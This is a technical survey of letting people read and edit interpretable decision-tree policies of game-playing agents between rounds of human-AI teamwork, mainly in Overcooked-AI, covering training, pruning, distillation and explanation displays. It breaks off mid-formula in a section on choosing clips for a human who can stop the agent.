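# Letting people edit a learned agent's policy between rounds of teamwork

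## What it means to edit a teammate's policy between rounds

Human-machine teaming is the study of people and software agents that carry out a task together. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and takes an action until the task ends. In a game, it might control one character while a person controls another. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Researchers have mostly tried to train policies that work well with any partner from the start. Policy editing instead assumes that the first version will suit some partners badly. After a round of play (one complete attempt at the task, which many papers call an episode), the person looks at the agent's rules, changes them, and plays again with the changed agent.

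In the usual notation a policy π(a | o) gives the probability of action a after observation o. Reinforcement learning finds such a policy by trial and error. The environment returns a number at each step, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When two players share a task, what happens next depends on both players' actions, so the total depends on the partner too. Training therefore needs a partner, and that partner is nearly always another program: a copy of the agent itself (self-play), a population of other agents, or a model fitted to recordings of people. The resulting policy does well with partners like those. How it does with somebody who plays differently is an open matter until somebody tries.

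A neural network is a black-box policy because its rule is spread across thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can read from them what the agent will do when, for example, the pot is full and its partner is holding a dish. A white-box policy is one whose actual decision rules a person can read, and the standard example is a small decision tree. Each decision node tests one feature of the situation, such as whether the pot is full, and each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds an action or a set of actions with probabilities. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the main source on this kind of editing, stresses that its tree is the model that reinforcement learning produced. If the tree were only a simplified picture of a hidden network, editing it would not change the agent's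 behavior.

The person first plays a full round with the unedited trained agent, then opens an interface that displays the tree. There they can add or remove decision nodes, change the feature that a node tests, or give a leaf a different action or different odds, with no time limit. The interface then displays the edited tree, and the next round starts with the edited agent. Paleja and colleagues call this human-led policy modification. The policy stays fixed during a round, so the person always plays with a version they have had the chance to look at.

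### Overcooked-AI

Most of the experiments use Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns both players 20 points. At each timestep a player can step in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever they are facing. Because the players share the score, neither can gain at the other's expense, and the difficulty is almost all coordination.

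The map determines how the two cooks need to coordinate. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates them and neither can serve a soup alone. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop around a central counter, where cooks walking in opposite directions block each other.

Paleja and colleagues changed the game in ways that made a readable policy feasible. Their agent observes 13 yes-or-no features covering what each cook is holding and the state of the pots and counters. It chooses among macro-actions, which are multi-step actions treated as one choice, such as "get an onion", and a path planner works out the individual steps. The small set of features and the macro-actions keep the trees small. They also made the two players move simultaneously, so that a machine's speed could not dominate the score, and cut the round to 200 timesteps. A new map, Optional Collaboration, has tomatoes as well as onions.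 A soup that mixes the two earns 50 points and a single-ingredient soup earns 30, with a few points for useful steps along the way. Scores from different maps and different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Why anyone would want to edit

The argument for editing starts from two demonstrations that Paleja and colleagues give before their main experiment. In the first, they played on Coordination Ring with a publicly available agent from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 work. Carroll and colleagues had recorded pairs of people playing (about 16 games per map), fitted a network to imitate them, and then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with the imitator as its partner.

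On this map, two players can avoid walking around the ring by standing still and passing ingredients across the central counter. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) report on their project page that two humans who play this way do very well. When a human tried it with the trained agent, the team scored 0. The human put an ingredient on the counter at the start, and the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining round before placing an onion in a pot. Through repeated play, the human then learned that the agent tended to fetch and carry its own ingredients clockwise around the ring, and adapted to that. That team scored 40, which is two soups at the original 20 points each.

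Paleja and colleagues suggest that the imitated humans may never have played the handover strategy, in which case training gave the agent no experience of it. This seems likely enough, but the demonstration covers only one agent and one way of playing, so it shows less than the score of 0 suggests. In a 60-person study by Carroll and colleagues, agents trained by the same method did better with people on Coordination Ring than self-play agents did, and better than pairs of humans. So agents of this kind typically worked well with people, and the score of 0 came from a reasonable strategy that the agent could not take up. The agent is also old. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, report average scores from about 96 to 166 for nine methods on the same map, over 400 timesteps with other programs as partners.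 Those averages don't show whether any of the nine would pick up an onion that a person had left on the counter.

Also, the frozen agent was a neural network, so nobody could have repaired it by editing. The episode is therefore evidence of a need, but not evidence that editing meets it.

The second demonstration is stronger because it measures how much the team is missing. Paleja and colleagues scripted two strategies for Optional Collaboration. In one, each cook makes single-ingredient soups alone, and the pair scores 306. In the other, the cooks pass ingredients across the counter, which takes longer but allows mixed soups, and the pair scores 408. They then trained a black-box agent with Fictitious Co-Play, a 2021 method that trains an agent with many partners of different skill. The agent averaged 295 with its synthetic partner, close to the solitary strategy, and people who played with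 it did not score much higher.

They conjecture that the cause is the mix of training partners. They saved each of 32 agents at an early, a middle and a late stage of training, which gave 96 partners. The 32 early versions act more or less at random. An agent that must score points with such a partner would learn to do the whole job itself, and would keep doing so with a competent partner. Training without the early versions would test this.

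In both demonstrations the human's strategy also scored better, but people sometimes prefer a strategy that scores worse. Better training on the score won't necessarily help an agent cooperate with them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. A partner population trained on the score alone makes only onion soup. When a person sets out to make tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. Under the reward it was given, that agent has nothing to correct. It lacks information about what the person wants, and an edit is one way for the person to provide it.

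The gap between self-play and human coordination also appears outside Overcooked. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 participants herded virtual cows with one of three agents, which differed only in how they chose the next animal. The agent that followed a few simple rules derived from human play came closest to the patterns of two people herding together, followed by an agent trained alongside the rule-based one, and then the self-play agent. Measuring resemblance to human pairs favored the rule-based agent, because its rules came from human play.

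Training methods have also advanced, and they offer another way to improve teamwork. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, warn that training against ever more varied partners may still produce robust but static generalists that are poor at keeping good teamwork going. They add a training reward for steering play towards patterns of teamwork that scored well before, and their method beat the diversity-based methods they compared it with. If this approach succeeds, fewer agents will freeze at the counter. The tomato soup would remain a problem, because no pattern that scored well before includes it.

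### Editing compared with rewarding, demonstrating and taking over

People have other ways to change what an agent does. Suppose the cook on Coordination Ring wants the agent to leave onions on the central counter instead of carrying them around it.

People could reward the agent by watching it and scoring what it does. In the simplest form, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), each score is one number for how desirable the observed action was, and the agent uses these numbers to adjust its policy. People could also demonstrate, playing the agent's part themselves so that it can imitate the recording. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) separates demonstration from correction, in which the person supplies an improved version of a flawed stretch of the agent's behaviour. Or people could take over during the task.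 In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), they watch the agent on a screen and take control with a gamepad or keyboard, and the system learns from these moments.

All of these supply data, and an algorithm then has to work out what change the data call for. That requires an assumption about the person. One method in the 2019 survey assumes that a trainer's feedback is correct with some fixed probability. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method for teaching robots through interventions, go further and model the decision to step in. For a person whose own choice in state s would be action a, the probability of intervening is

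Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c ).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the person's own action, E[Q(s, a′)] is the value they expect from whatever the robot is about to do, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ converts the difference into a probability. The model lets the algorithm learn from moments when the person does nothing, since leaving the robot alone suggests that its action was good enough. This makes better use of scarce data, but it can mislead the algorithm if the person did nothing because they were looking elsewhere.

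An edit needs no such model. The person changes a leaf directly, for example so that an agent holding an onion puts it on the counter when the pot is not yet full. The conditions above the leaf determine when the new rule applies, whereas after a demonstration the learning algorithm determines whether "onions on the counter" applies to tomatoes too.

Editing requires the person to know the rule and be able to express it in the available features. Many people can play the handover strategy smoothly but would struggle to write it down. A rule about which way the partner is walking can't be written at all, because the features cover only held objects, pots and counters. A demonstration has neither requirement, so I don't expect editing to replace it for skills that people can perform but can't easily describe.

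The line between editing a policy and influencing it in other ways is not perfectly sharp. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a category of descriptive feedback, in which a person comments on general features of behaviour rather than single instances. Such feedback is close in content to an edit, but the agent still has to learn from it. In *InterPReT* (2026), the user's instructions restructure the policy and the user's demonstrations then train its weights, so one session combines editing and training. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) gave players of Overcooked-AI a panel on which they could encourage their partner to deliver dishes, put onions in the pot or plate soup, or discourage it from doing so. Participants found partners more effective and more enjoyable when they had this control, which suggests that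 people value a direct say in what a teammate does. However, the panel only sets inputs to a fixed neural network whose rules stay hidden, so players control their partner without editing its policy.

### Four questions for a builder

The designer of an editable teammate must first decide what the person can read. A tree with three leaves is easy to understand, but one with 256 is too large to read in practice, even if it is technically a white box. The designer must then decide what the person can change. Paleja and colleagues let people rebuild the tree freely up to a depth of four, which allows at most 16 leaves, but did not let them add new features or macro-actions.

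A rule can be exactly what the person meant and still have effects they did not foresee, because it changes which situations the two cooks get into afterwards. In the 2024 system, the person saw the redrawn tree and went straight into the next round. Paleja and colleagues say a later version could simulate the edited policy in advance and check it for logical inconsistencies.

When a team scores higher in the round after an edit, the gain may come as much from practice as from the edit. Carroll and colleagues observed that people learn the agent's habits as they play and adjust their own movements to suit, even when the agent never changes. For this reason, the 50-participant experiment of 2024 included groups who played the same number of rounds with an agent that nobody could edit.

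## Training a policy that a person can read and change

A decision tree is easy to read but awkward to train by reinforcement learning. The usual algorithms calculate gradients, which are the rates at which the expected reward would change as each number in the policy changes, and then move all the numbers in the direction that increases the reward. A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, because moving its threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 usually changes nothing and occasionally flips the decision. The Interpretable Discrete Control Tree (IDCT), the tree that Paleja and colleagues gave people to edit, avoids this problem by using two versions of every test, one for acting and one for learning.

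### From a soft test to a yes-or-no question

The IDCT builds on the differentiable decision tree, a neural network whose parts form a tree. Each decision node computes

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))).

Here x is the list of features the agent observes, w holds one weight per feature, b is a threshold and α sets how steep the curve is. The output y is the probability that the node's test is true. A node like this is soft. It weighs all the features together, and in a fully soft tree every leaf contributes to the action in proportion to the probability of reaching it. Gradients are easy to compute, but a person following the tree would have to add up 13 weighted features at every node.

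Earlier methods trained the soft tree and then converted it into a readable one. They kept only the largest weight in each node and made α infinite, which turns the curve into a step. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reports scores before and after this conversion. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 1,000, the score fell from 1,000 to 5. On a lane-keeping task, it fell from 465 to about −43,500.

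An example with one node shows why. Suppose the node has two features, with weights 2 and 1, and a threshold of 1. For the input (0, 3) and α = 1, the soft node computes 2·0 + 1·3 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 for yes. If the conversion keeps only the larger weight, it drops the second feature, which the tree had learned to rely on. The node then computes 2·0 − 1 = −1 and outputs no.

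The 2022 paper addresses this by converting every node at every step of training, so that the agent always acts on the simple test. In its worked example, the same node receives the input (2, 3). The first feature has the larger weight, so the node computes 2·2 − 1 = 3, which the curve turns into 0.95. This is above one half, so the result is yes. The test simplifies to x₁ > 1/2. In Overcooked, every feature is 0 or 1, so a test of this form checks whether one particular thing is true.

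Rounding 0.95 up to 1 destroys the gradient again, and the straight-through estimator puts it back. In CORE Robotics Lab's *ICCT Implementation* (2022), the code released with the driving paper, the trick takes one line:

output = hard − copy(soft) + soft.

In the example, hard is 1 and soft is 0.95. The copy has the same value as soft, so the two cancel, the output is exactly 1, and the agent follows the yes branch. When the program computes gradients, it treats the copy as a constant, so only the last term varies and training updates the weights as if the node's output were 0.95. The code selects each node's feature in the same way, so a node can switch to another feature during training if that feature's weight exceeds the current feature's weight.

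The gradient is approximate because it is computed from a soft policy that the agent never uses to act. But the policy needs no conversion at the end of training. CORE Robotics Lab reports that its trees perform identically before and after the program writes them out as plain decision trees.

### Leaves and a simulated partner

Each leaf of the IDCT holds probabilities for the macro-actions. A leaf might give "get an onion" 70% and "get a dish" 30%, and the agent draws one when it reaches that leaf. Paleja and colleagues also tried policies that always take the same action in the same situation. These may be easier to understand, but they did not perform as well in training.

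One possible reason is that a small tree with one fixed action per leaf can't use more macro-actions than it has leaves. A cook who supplies a partner across a barrier has to fetch onions, fetch dishes and put both on the counter. Two leaves are enough for this, one for empty hands and one for full hands, but only if the choice between onions and dishes is random when the cook's hands are empty. The reader then learns the odds of the agent's next action but not which action it will take.

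Paleja and colleagues pair the tree with a second policy that stands in for the human and train both at the same time with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), each on its own record of play. After the pair has played for a while, PPO estimates an advantage Âₜ for every action taken, which is how much better things went afterwards than expected from that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

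PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of play, so a lucky round can't overhaul it. The ratio ρₜ is an action's new probability divided by its old one. When an action turned out well, PPO rewards raising its probability only until ρₜ reaches 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the reward for raising a probability of 0.50 stops at 0.60. Training one agent took about 12 hours on a single core of a desktop computer.

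A readable tree has the same partner problem as a network, since it too learns to suit the cook it trained with.

### A penalty that can't work as printed

The printed objective combines PPO with a term meant to keep the leaves simple. With ρₜ for the ratio, it is

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ ) ] + Σₗ λ|aₗ|,

and training looks for the parameters θ that maximise L. The function clip holds ρₜ between the two limits, aₗ is the distribution over actions at leaf l, and λ is 0.0001. Paleja and colleagues describe the last term as an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of absolute values) that discourages leaves from spreading their odds over many actions.

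If aₗ is a set of probabilities, the penalty can't make any leaf simpler, because their absolute values always sum to 1. An even choice between two actions gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a certain choice gives 1 + 0 = 1. With 256 leaves, the term adds 0.0256 to L whatever the policy does, so its gradient is zero. The term's sign also looks wrong, because training maximises L and a penalty added to L acts as a bonus, but the sign makes no difference when the gradient is zero.

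Perhaps the training program applied the term to each leaf's raw scores, which don't have to sum to 1, before converting them to probabilities. If the leaf uses the standard softmax conversion, a true penalty would shrink the scores towards zero and make the probabilities more even, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. The printed plus sign would then often help, because it pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. Subtracting each leaf's entropy, −Σ p log p, would do what the description says, since entropy is 0.69 for an even choice between two actions and 0 when one action is certain.

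The older driving code also has an L1 option, but it applies to linear formulas in the tree's leaves. Each leaf can hold a small formula that turns features into steering or acceleration, and the L1 term pushes the formula's coefficients towards zero so that fewer features matter. The penalty can work there because the coefficients don't have to sum to 1. The IDCT's leaves have no such formula. The term may have been carried over from the older design, but that is a guess, and the driving code doesn't show what the IDCT's program penalised. Anyone rebuilding the method should check the IDCT's own training code before relying on the equation. Simple leaves in the finished tree wouldn't show what was penalised either, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate the odds anyway when one action is clearly better.

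### Pruning a large tree

A person can't read a tree with 256 leaves, but such a tree is easier to train. Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 leaves on Forced Coordination and found that larger trees reached higher scores. So they train a large tree and then remove the parts that no observation can reach, which they call contextual pruning.

The algorithm starts at the root with the full range of each feature, here 0 to 1, and works down level by level. At each node, it compares the threshold with the range that the tests above allow. If the threshold lies outside that range, the test can have only one result, so the algorithm marks the node for removal. Otherwise, it narrows the range for each branch and continues.

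Take an invented tree with four leaves:

- Is "pot full" above 0.6?
  - Yes: is "pot full" above 0.3?
    - Yes: get a dish.
    - No: get an onion.
  - No: is "partner holds a dish" above 1.4?
    - Yes: serve the soup.
    - No: get an onion.

Under the root's yes branch, "pot full" is between 0.6 and 1. The next node tests whether it is above 0.3, which is always true there, so the agent never reaches that node's "get an onion" leaf. Under the no branch, the agent never reaches "serve the soup", because that would require a yes-or-no feature to be above 1.4. Pruning leaves one rule, which is to get a dish if the pot is full and an onion otherwise. The agent still acts as it did before in every situation that can occur.

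Read literally, the published algorithm would miss some repeats. If the second threshold were 0.8, it would lie inside the range from 0.6 to 1, so the algorithm would keep the node, even though a feature that can only be 0 or 1 must be 1 if it is above 0.6. Rounding the range to the values a feature can take would catch this case too.

After pruning, the 256-leaf trees had two leaves on Forced Coordination and three on Optional Collaboration. (Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) swap the two counts on their project page, but the paper gives them as above several times.) The paper also describes the reduction as 64 to 128 times "in tree depth", which can only refer to the number of leaves, since a balanced 256-leaf tree is eight levels deep.

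Training may account for little of this shrinkage. The driving code draws each starting threshold b from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each weight uniformly between 0 and 1. With 13 features, the largest weight in a node averages about 0.93. The node can separate a feature value of 0 from a value of 1 only if b falls between 0 and that weight, which happens about 32% of the time. If the IDCT starts from the same values, an untrained 256-leaf tree has on average about 1.32⁸ ≈ 9 leaves that any observation can reach, and an 8-leaf tree has about 1.32³ ≈ 2.

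This rough calculation would also explain why small trees trained worse. They start with hardly any working tests, so they are less likely than large trees to contain a useful one. Paleja and colleagues offer a similar explanation by analogy with the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that large networks train well because they are likely to contain a small part with good starting values.

### What the features and macro-actions leave out

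A tree with two leaves can control the agent in a kitchen because most of the skill is in a separate path planner, which recalculates the agent's route at every timestep. Without macro-actions, the tree would have to choose each step, such as north or east, and would need the positions of both cooks, the counters and the pots as inputs.

The 13 yes-or-no features help in the same way. They allow at most 2¹³ = 8,192 different observations, many of which can't occur in play. Because each feature has only two values, a path never needs to test the same feature twice.

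The same choices limit what a person can tell the agent to do. "Don't start another soup when there are only 15 timesteps left" requires a clock, which the features don't include. "Take turns with me" requires a record of who went last, but the tree uses only the current state. A person can't ask for the onion to be put within easy reach, because the macro-action "place ingredient on counter" doesn't specify which counter. Nor can they edit the agent's routes, because the path planner isn't in the tree.

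A designer could add a clock or the partner's position as features, but people would then have more options to read through and probably a larger tree. Paleja and colleagues suggest policies that work at several levels of abstraction, so that people could choose between finer control and a smaller tree. For a kitchen with two cooks, it might be more practical to ask people which strategies they want to play and then check that the features can express them.

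### The cost in simulated reward

Before any person played, Paleja and colleagues ran each trained agent 50 times with the simulated partner it had trained with. The readable agent scored lower on both maps.

| Map | IDCT | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315.22 ± 14.59 | 403.16 ± 16.08 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171.46 ± 18.89 | 295.02 ± 1.86 |

The tree earned 78% of the network's score on Forced Coordination and 58% on Optional Collaboration. On Forced Coordination, a soup is worth 60 points, plus 3 for each ingredient put in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish and 5 for picking up the soup. If a soup takes three ingredients, as in the original game, the total is 77 points, so the tree fell short of the network by about one soup per round. On Optional Collaboration, a single-ingredient soup is worth 47 points counted the same way, so the tree made the equivalent of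 three or four soups and the network about six.

The whole difference can't be attributed to readability, because the training and the partners also differed. The network trained by Fictitious Co-Play with 96 partners, while the tree trained with one partner that was learning alongside it, and each then played with its own kind of partner. The experiment didn't include a network trained exactly as the tree was, which would have shown how much the tree format reduces performance.

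The scripted strategies suggest that training is a large part of the problem. On Optional Collaboration, two scripted cooks who work alone score 306, far above the tree's 171. Researchers could test this without recruiting participants by asking experts to write a 16-leaf tree that plays about as well as those scripts. If an expert can, the tree format allows a much better policy than training found. If no expert can, the problem is the features or the size limit, and a better training algorithm wouldn't help.

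In that paper's multi-lane traffic task, the best tree scored 1,281, about 3% more than the 1,240 scored by the best of three neural networks of different sizes. Paleja and colleagues claim that their trees match neural networks or beat them by up to 33%, but the 33% compares the best tree with the three networks' average of 966. Matching a network is still a good result, since the tree uses a few hundred numbers and the network uses thousands. But the leaves of that tree hold linear formulas, while the IDCT's leaves hold only fixed odds, and trees with fixed leaves did less well at driving.

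### Distilling a network into a tree

Another approach is to train the neural network first and then train a tree to imitate it. Researchers call this distillation, and the tree is a surrogate for the network. The simplest version fits the tree to a record of what the network does. This often fails because the tree's small mistakes lead it into situations the network never encountered, so the tree has no examples of what to do there.

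A method called VIPER deals with this by letting the tree play. Chen, Milani and colleagues, in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, describe its loop. The current tree plays some rounds, and the network labels each situation that came up with the action it would have taken. The algorithm then draws a training set in which a situation o appears in proportion to

V(o) − minₐ Q(o, a),

where V(o) is the total reward the network expects from that situation and Q(o, a) is what it expects after taking action a there. The difference is the cost of the worst possible mistake. Situations where a mistake would ruin a soup therefore turn up often, and situations where any action will do hardly appear. A new tree learns from this set, the loop repeats, and at the end the algorithm keeps the tree that scored best in test rounds.

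With several agents, each tree has to work with teammates that are also imperfect trees. To handle this, Chen and colleagues' method, HYDRAVIPER, averages the values over the whole team, so that training focuses every tree on the moments when coordination matters. They report that it matches state-of-the-art performance in a fraction of the running time on coordination benchmarks and simulated traffic lights. These tests have no human teammates, so they can't show how well such a tree would work with a person.

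The driving study includes trees trained both ways, which allows a direct comparison. Its distilled trees use DAgger, the general method that VIPER builds on. All the trees in the table have fixed leaves, with at most 32 per tree.

| Task | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 984.0 | 776.6 | 1,000.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 192.4 | 184.7 | 298.5 |
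| Lane Keeping | 374.2 | 395.2 | 478.2 |
| Single-Lane Ring | 120.5 | 121.5 | 121.7 |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1,271.7 | 1,249.4 | 1,011.9 |
| Figure-8 | 1,003.8 | 1,113.8 | 1,104.3 |

Neither distilling a tree from a network nor training one directly consistently scores higher. On Lunar Lander and Lane Keeping, the two trees score close to each other and well below the network. The comparison somewhat favors the distilled trees, because CORE Robotics Lab chose the best of five trained networks as the teacher for each task, while the directly trained trees' scores are averages over five runs.

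Editing a distilled tree changes the agent's behavior only if the tree controls the agent. Suppose a person sees the rule "if the pot is full, wait" and changes it to "if the pot is full, get a dish". If the tree is only an explanation and the network still controls the cook, the agent keeps waiting. The person may conclude that the edit was a bad idea, even though the agent never tried it. Chen and colleagues instead intend the tree to replace the network, so the edit takes effect in the next round. If the tree copied the network imperfectly, the score is lower, but the agent still follows the rules on the screen.

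A distilled tree could therefore be as good a starting point for human editing as an IDCT, and perhaps a better one. Distilling the Fictitious Co-Play network into 16 leaves might give people a stronger first version than the one that scored 171, though the tree would probably also tend to do the whole job itself, as the network does. Paleja and colleagues had no group that edited a distilled tree, so their experiment didn't test whether people would find such a tree easier to improve.

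More recent work hasn't shown that readable policies match networks as partners for people. In 2025 Chen and colleagues still cited unstable training and degraded performance as reasons not to train trees directly. Researchers have since had language models write policy trees as program code, which avoids the gradient problem, but these trees are limited to the features and actions their programs can use.

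## Helping the user understand the policy before changing it

When a round goes badly, the user has to find the rule responsible before they can fix it. They can read a tree with three leaves in seconds, but working out which leaf caused the failure takes longer, because a mistake often becomes visible some time after the decision that led to it.

### The fourth onion

Take an invented Overcooked agent whose tree includes these rules:

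- Is the agent holding an onion?
  - Yes: put it in the pot.
  - No: is the pot full?
    - Yes: get a dish.
    - No: get an onion.

The pot holds two onions and the user is carrying the third. The agent's hands are empty and the pot isn't full, so the agent goes to get an onion. Meanwhile, the user adds the third onion, which fills the pot. The agent always finishes a macro-action once it has started one, so it still comes back with a fourth onion and stands at the full pot holding it.

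After the round, the user remembers the agent standing there. The agent was following the rule "put it in the pot", so the user changes that leaf to "place ingredient on counter". In the next round, the agent carries every onion to the counter, including the ones the pot needs. The user changed the rule that was active when the problem became visible, but that rule hadn't caused the problem, and all the agent's useful deliveries depended on it.

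The "get an onion" leaf caused this because it applies regardless of what the partner is holding. A better edit would first test whether the partner already has an onion and, if so, send the agent for a dish. But that edit would work less well when the pot is empty, because both cooks should then be fetching onions.

Suppose instead that the user's hands were empty too, and they went for an onion after the agent had already set off for the last one. The scene at the pot looks the same, but this time the user caused the surplus. They could avoid it next time by getting a dish, without editing the policy. Only the earlier moment, when the agent chose "get an onion", shows whether the user was already carrying one.

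Software engineers call a visible mistake a failure and its underlying cause a fault, and *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to agents. The fault can lie outside the tree. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) reports that military debriefs typically sort errors into perception, decision-making and execution. In Overcooked, a decision error would be a bad rule, which the user can repair by editing the tree. Editing wouldn't repair a perception error, which would be a wrong feature value, or an execution error, which would be a bad route from the path planner.

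By editing a policy, a user can sometimes hide a fault that lies outside it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan a test in which an agent cools a data center using a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. If the agent's policy were a decision tree, a user could get it working again by raising its temperature thresholds by 5°C, but those thresholds would be wrong once a technician replaced the sensor.

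### What each display leaves out

The full tree lists every rule, including those that didn't fire in the last round, and shows which situations share a leaf. From it, the user could have seen that "put it in the pot" applies to every onion the agent carries. It doesn't show how often the agent reaches each leaf or what tends to happen afterwards, and the tree above contains nothing about a surplus onion.

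Highlighting the path through the tree at a given moment shows which rule fired. The user still has to pick the right moment, since the path highlighted at the full pot ends in the wrong leaf to edit. A highlighted path can also make the agent's choice look more certain than it was. When a leaf gives probabilities for several actions, a badly timed action may just be an unlikely draw, but the path looks the same whichever action the agent draws.

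A summary in words can be as short as "getting an onion", which lets a busy partner see what the agent is doing but not why. Language models can produce longer explanations and answer questions. Gu and colleagues built a review tool for Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building with blocks. It replays a round from both players' viewpoints, marks the agent's decision points on the timeline, and adds a chat window connected to GPT-4. GPT-4 works from a log, not the video. The log includes which branches of the agent's tree were active. In their example, the agent keeps chopping wood although the human already has enough for the whole house, and the user asks which phase of its tree the agent was in.

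They had planned a user study of the tool but had not run it. They also cite earlier work on robots in which language models gave explanations that were clear but not always accurate. With a small tree, the user can check such an explanation against the highlighted path, so it makes sense to show both.

Clips of play show what the rules lead to when a partner is present. A clip that starts when the agent sets off for the onion would have shown who caused the surplus. But clips don't show the conditions that trigger an action. Someone who watches the agent fetch ten onions can't tell whether it checks the pot first.

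Seeing altered situations can help users understand a policy. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 study of an agent that played Space Invaders with its own ship's position masked from its view. When non-experts saw counterfactual states, changed versions of a situation in which the agent would act differently, the rate at which they identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. With a decision tree, a user can do something similar by changing one answer and following the other branch.

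Nobody knows which of these displays leads to the best edits. Rachum and colleagues propose to measure this by breaking an agent on purpose, having a language-model coding agent repair it with the help of one explanation method, and scoring the method by how well the repaired agent performs. They have published the design but no results, and they acknowledge that a method that helps a language model may not help a person as much. Each of these displays describes a single policy, and comparing an old policy with its edited version is a separate problem.

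### The 2021 experiments on explanations

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) report two experiments, first presented in 2021, in which a person builds a house in Minecraft while an agent gathers materials and makes parts. The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as decision trees with four leaves each. One tree infers what the person is doing, and another uses that inference to choose the agent's next action.

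The first experiment measured situational awareness, which is how well a person perceives their surroundings, understands them and predicts what will happen next. Here, perception meant knowing what the agent was doing or how much wood was in the shared chest. Understanding meant knowing how the agent made decisions, such as whether it took having a pickaxe into account. Prediction meant anticipating the agent's behavior, such as knowing what the human could do to make it chop wood.

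Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase stating the agent's current status, and the tree with the active path highlighted. Play stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions. The explanations made no significant difference at the first level, where seeing both players' screens seems to have been enough. Both the phrase and the tree improved understanding of the agent's decisions, and Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues report in the supplement that the tree improved it more. Only the tree significantly improved prediction over no explanation.

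The gain in understanding is partly a result of how it was measured, because some questions are about which facts the agent uses, and the tree lists those facts. The gain in prediction matters more for editing. One question is about what must be true for the agent to mine cobblestone, which a person would need to know before changing that rule.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played alongside the agent. Each built the house alone first, then three times with the agent, once under each condition. The agent ran the same program each time, but participants believed they were meeting three different agents. Half the participants saw explanations only of how the agent chose its actions, and the other half also saw its inference about what they were doing. The measure was how long it took to finish the house.

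The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, and also faster than with the tree, which gave them no significant benefit over no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without, and slower still when they also saw the agent's inference about them. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations took more of the experts' attention than the information justified, since the agent already behaved much as an expert would expect.

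That explanation is plausible, but Paleja and colleagues' workload questionnaire doesn't support it, because reported workload didn't differ significantly between the conditions. The groups were also small, and the researchers formed them after seeing the solo times. "Novice" here means a slower Minecraft player, so the result is weak evidence about people who struggle to read a tree.

The results are only weak evidence against showing a tree between rounds. These participants had to read while the clock was running, whereas a person editing an agent can study the tree for as long as they like. They also couldn't change what they read, and in the 2024 cooking experiment, seeing the tree without editing it gave no measured benefit either.

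Participants' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. Both novices and experts rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they had the tree than when they had no explanation, although the agent was the same and the experts worked more slowly with explanations. A designer who chose a display by asking users which agent they preferred would probably choose the tree, even for users it slows down.

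### Choosing clips for a person who can stop the agent

A person choosing which branch of a policy to edit needs to know where the policy fails, as does a driver who can take over from a self-driving car. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies how to pick clips that show a person where an agent fails. In its setup, a human operator can stop the agent at any step and take over for a fixed time, but each takeover carries a penalty. The operator has to step in often enough to limit the agent's mistakes without stopping it so often that it is little used.

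Before any of this, the operator watches a summary, which is a small set of the agent's recorded runs. The method scores a candidate summary S by

Score(S) = (1/|D|) Σ log P_S(a | s),

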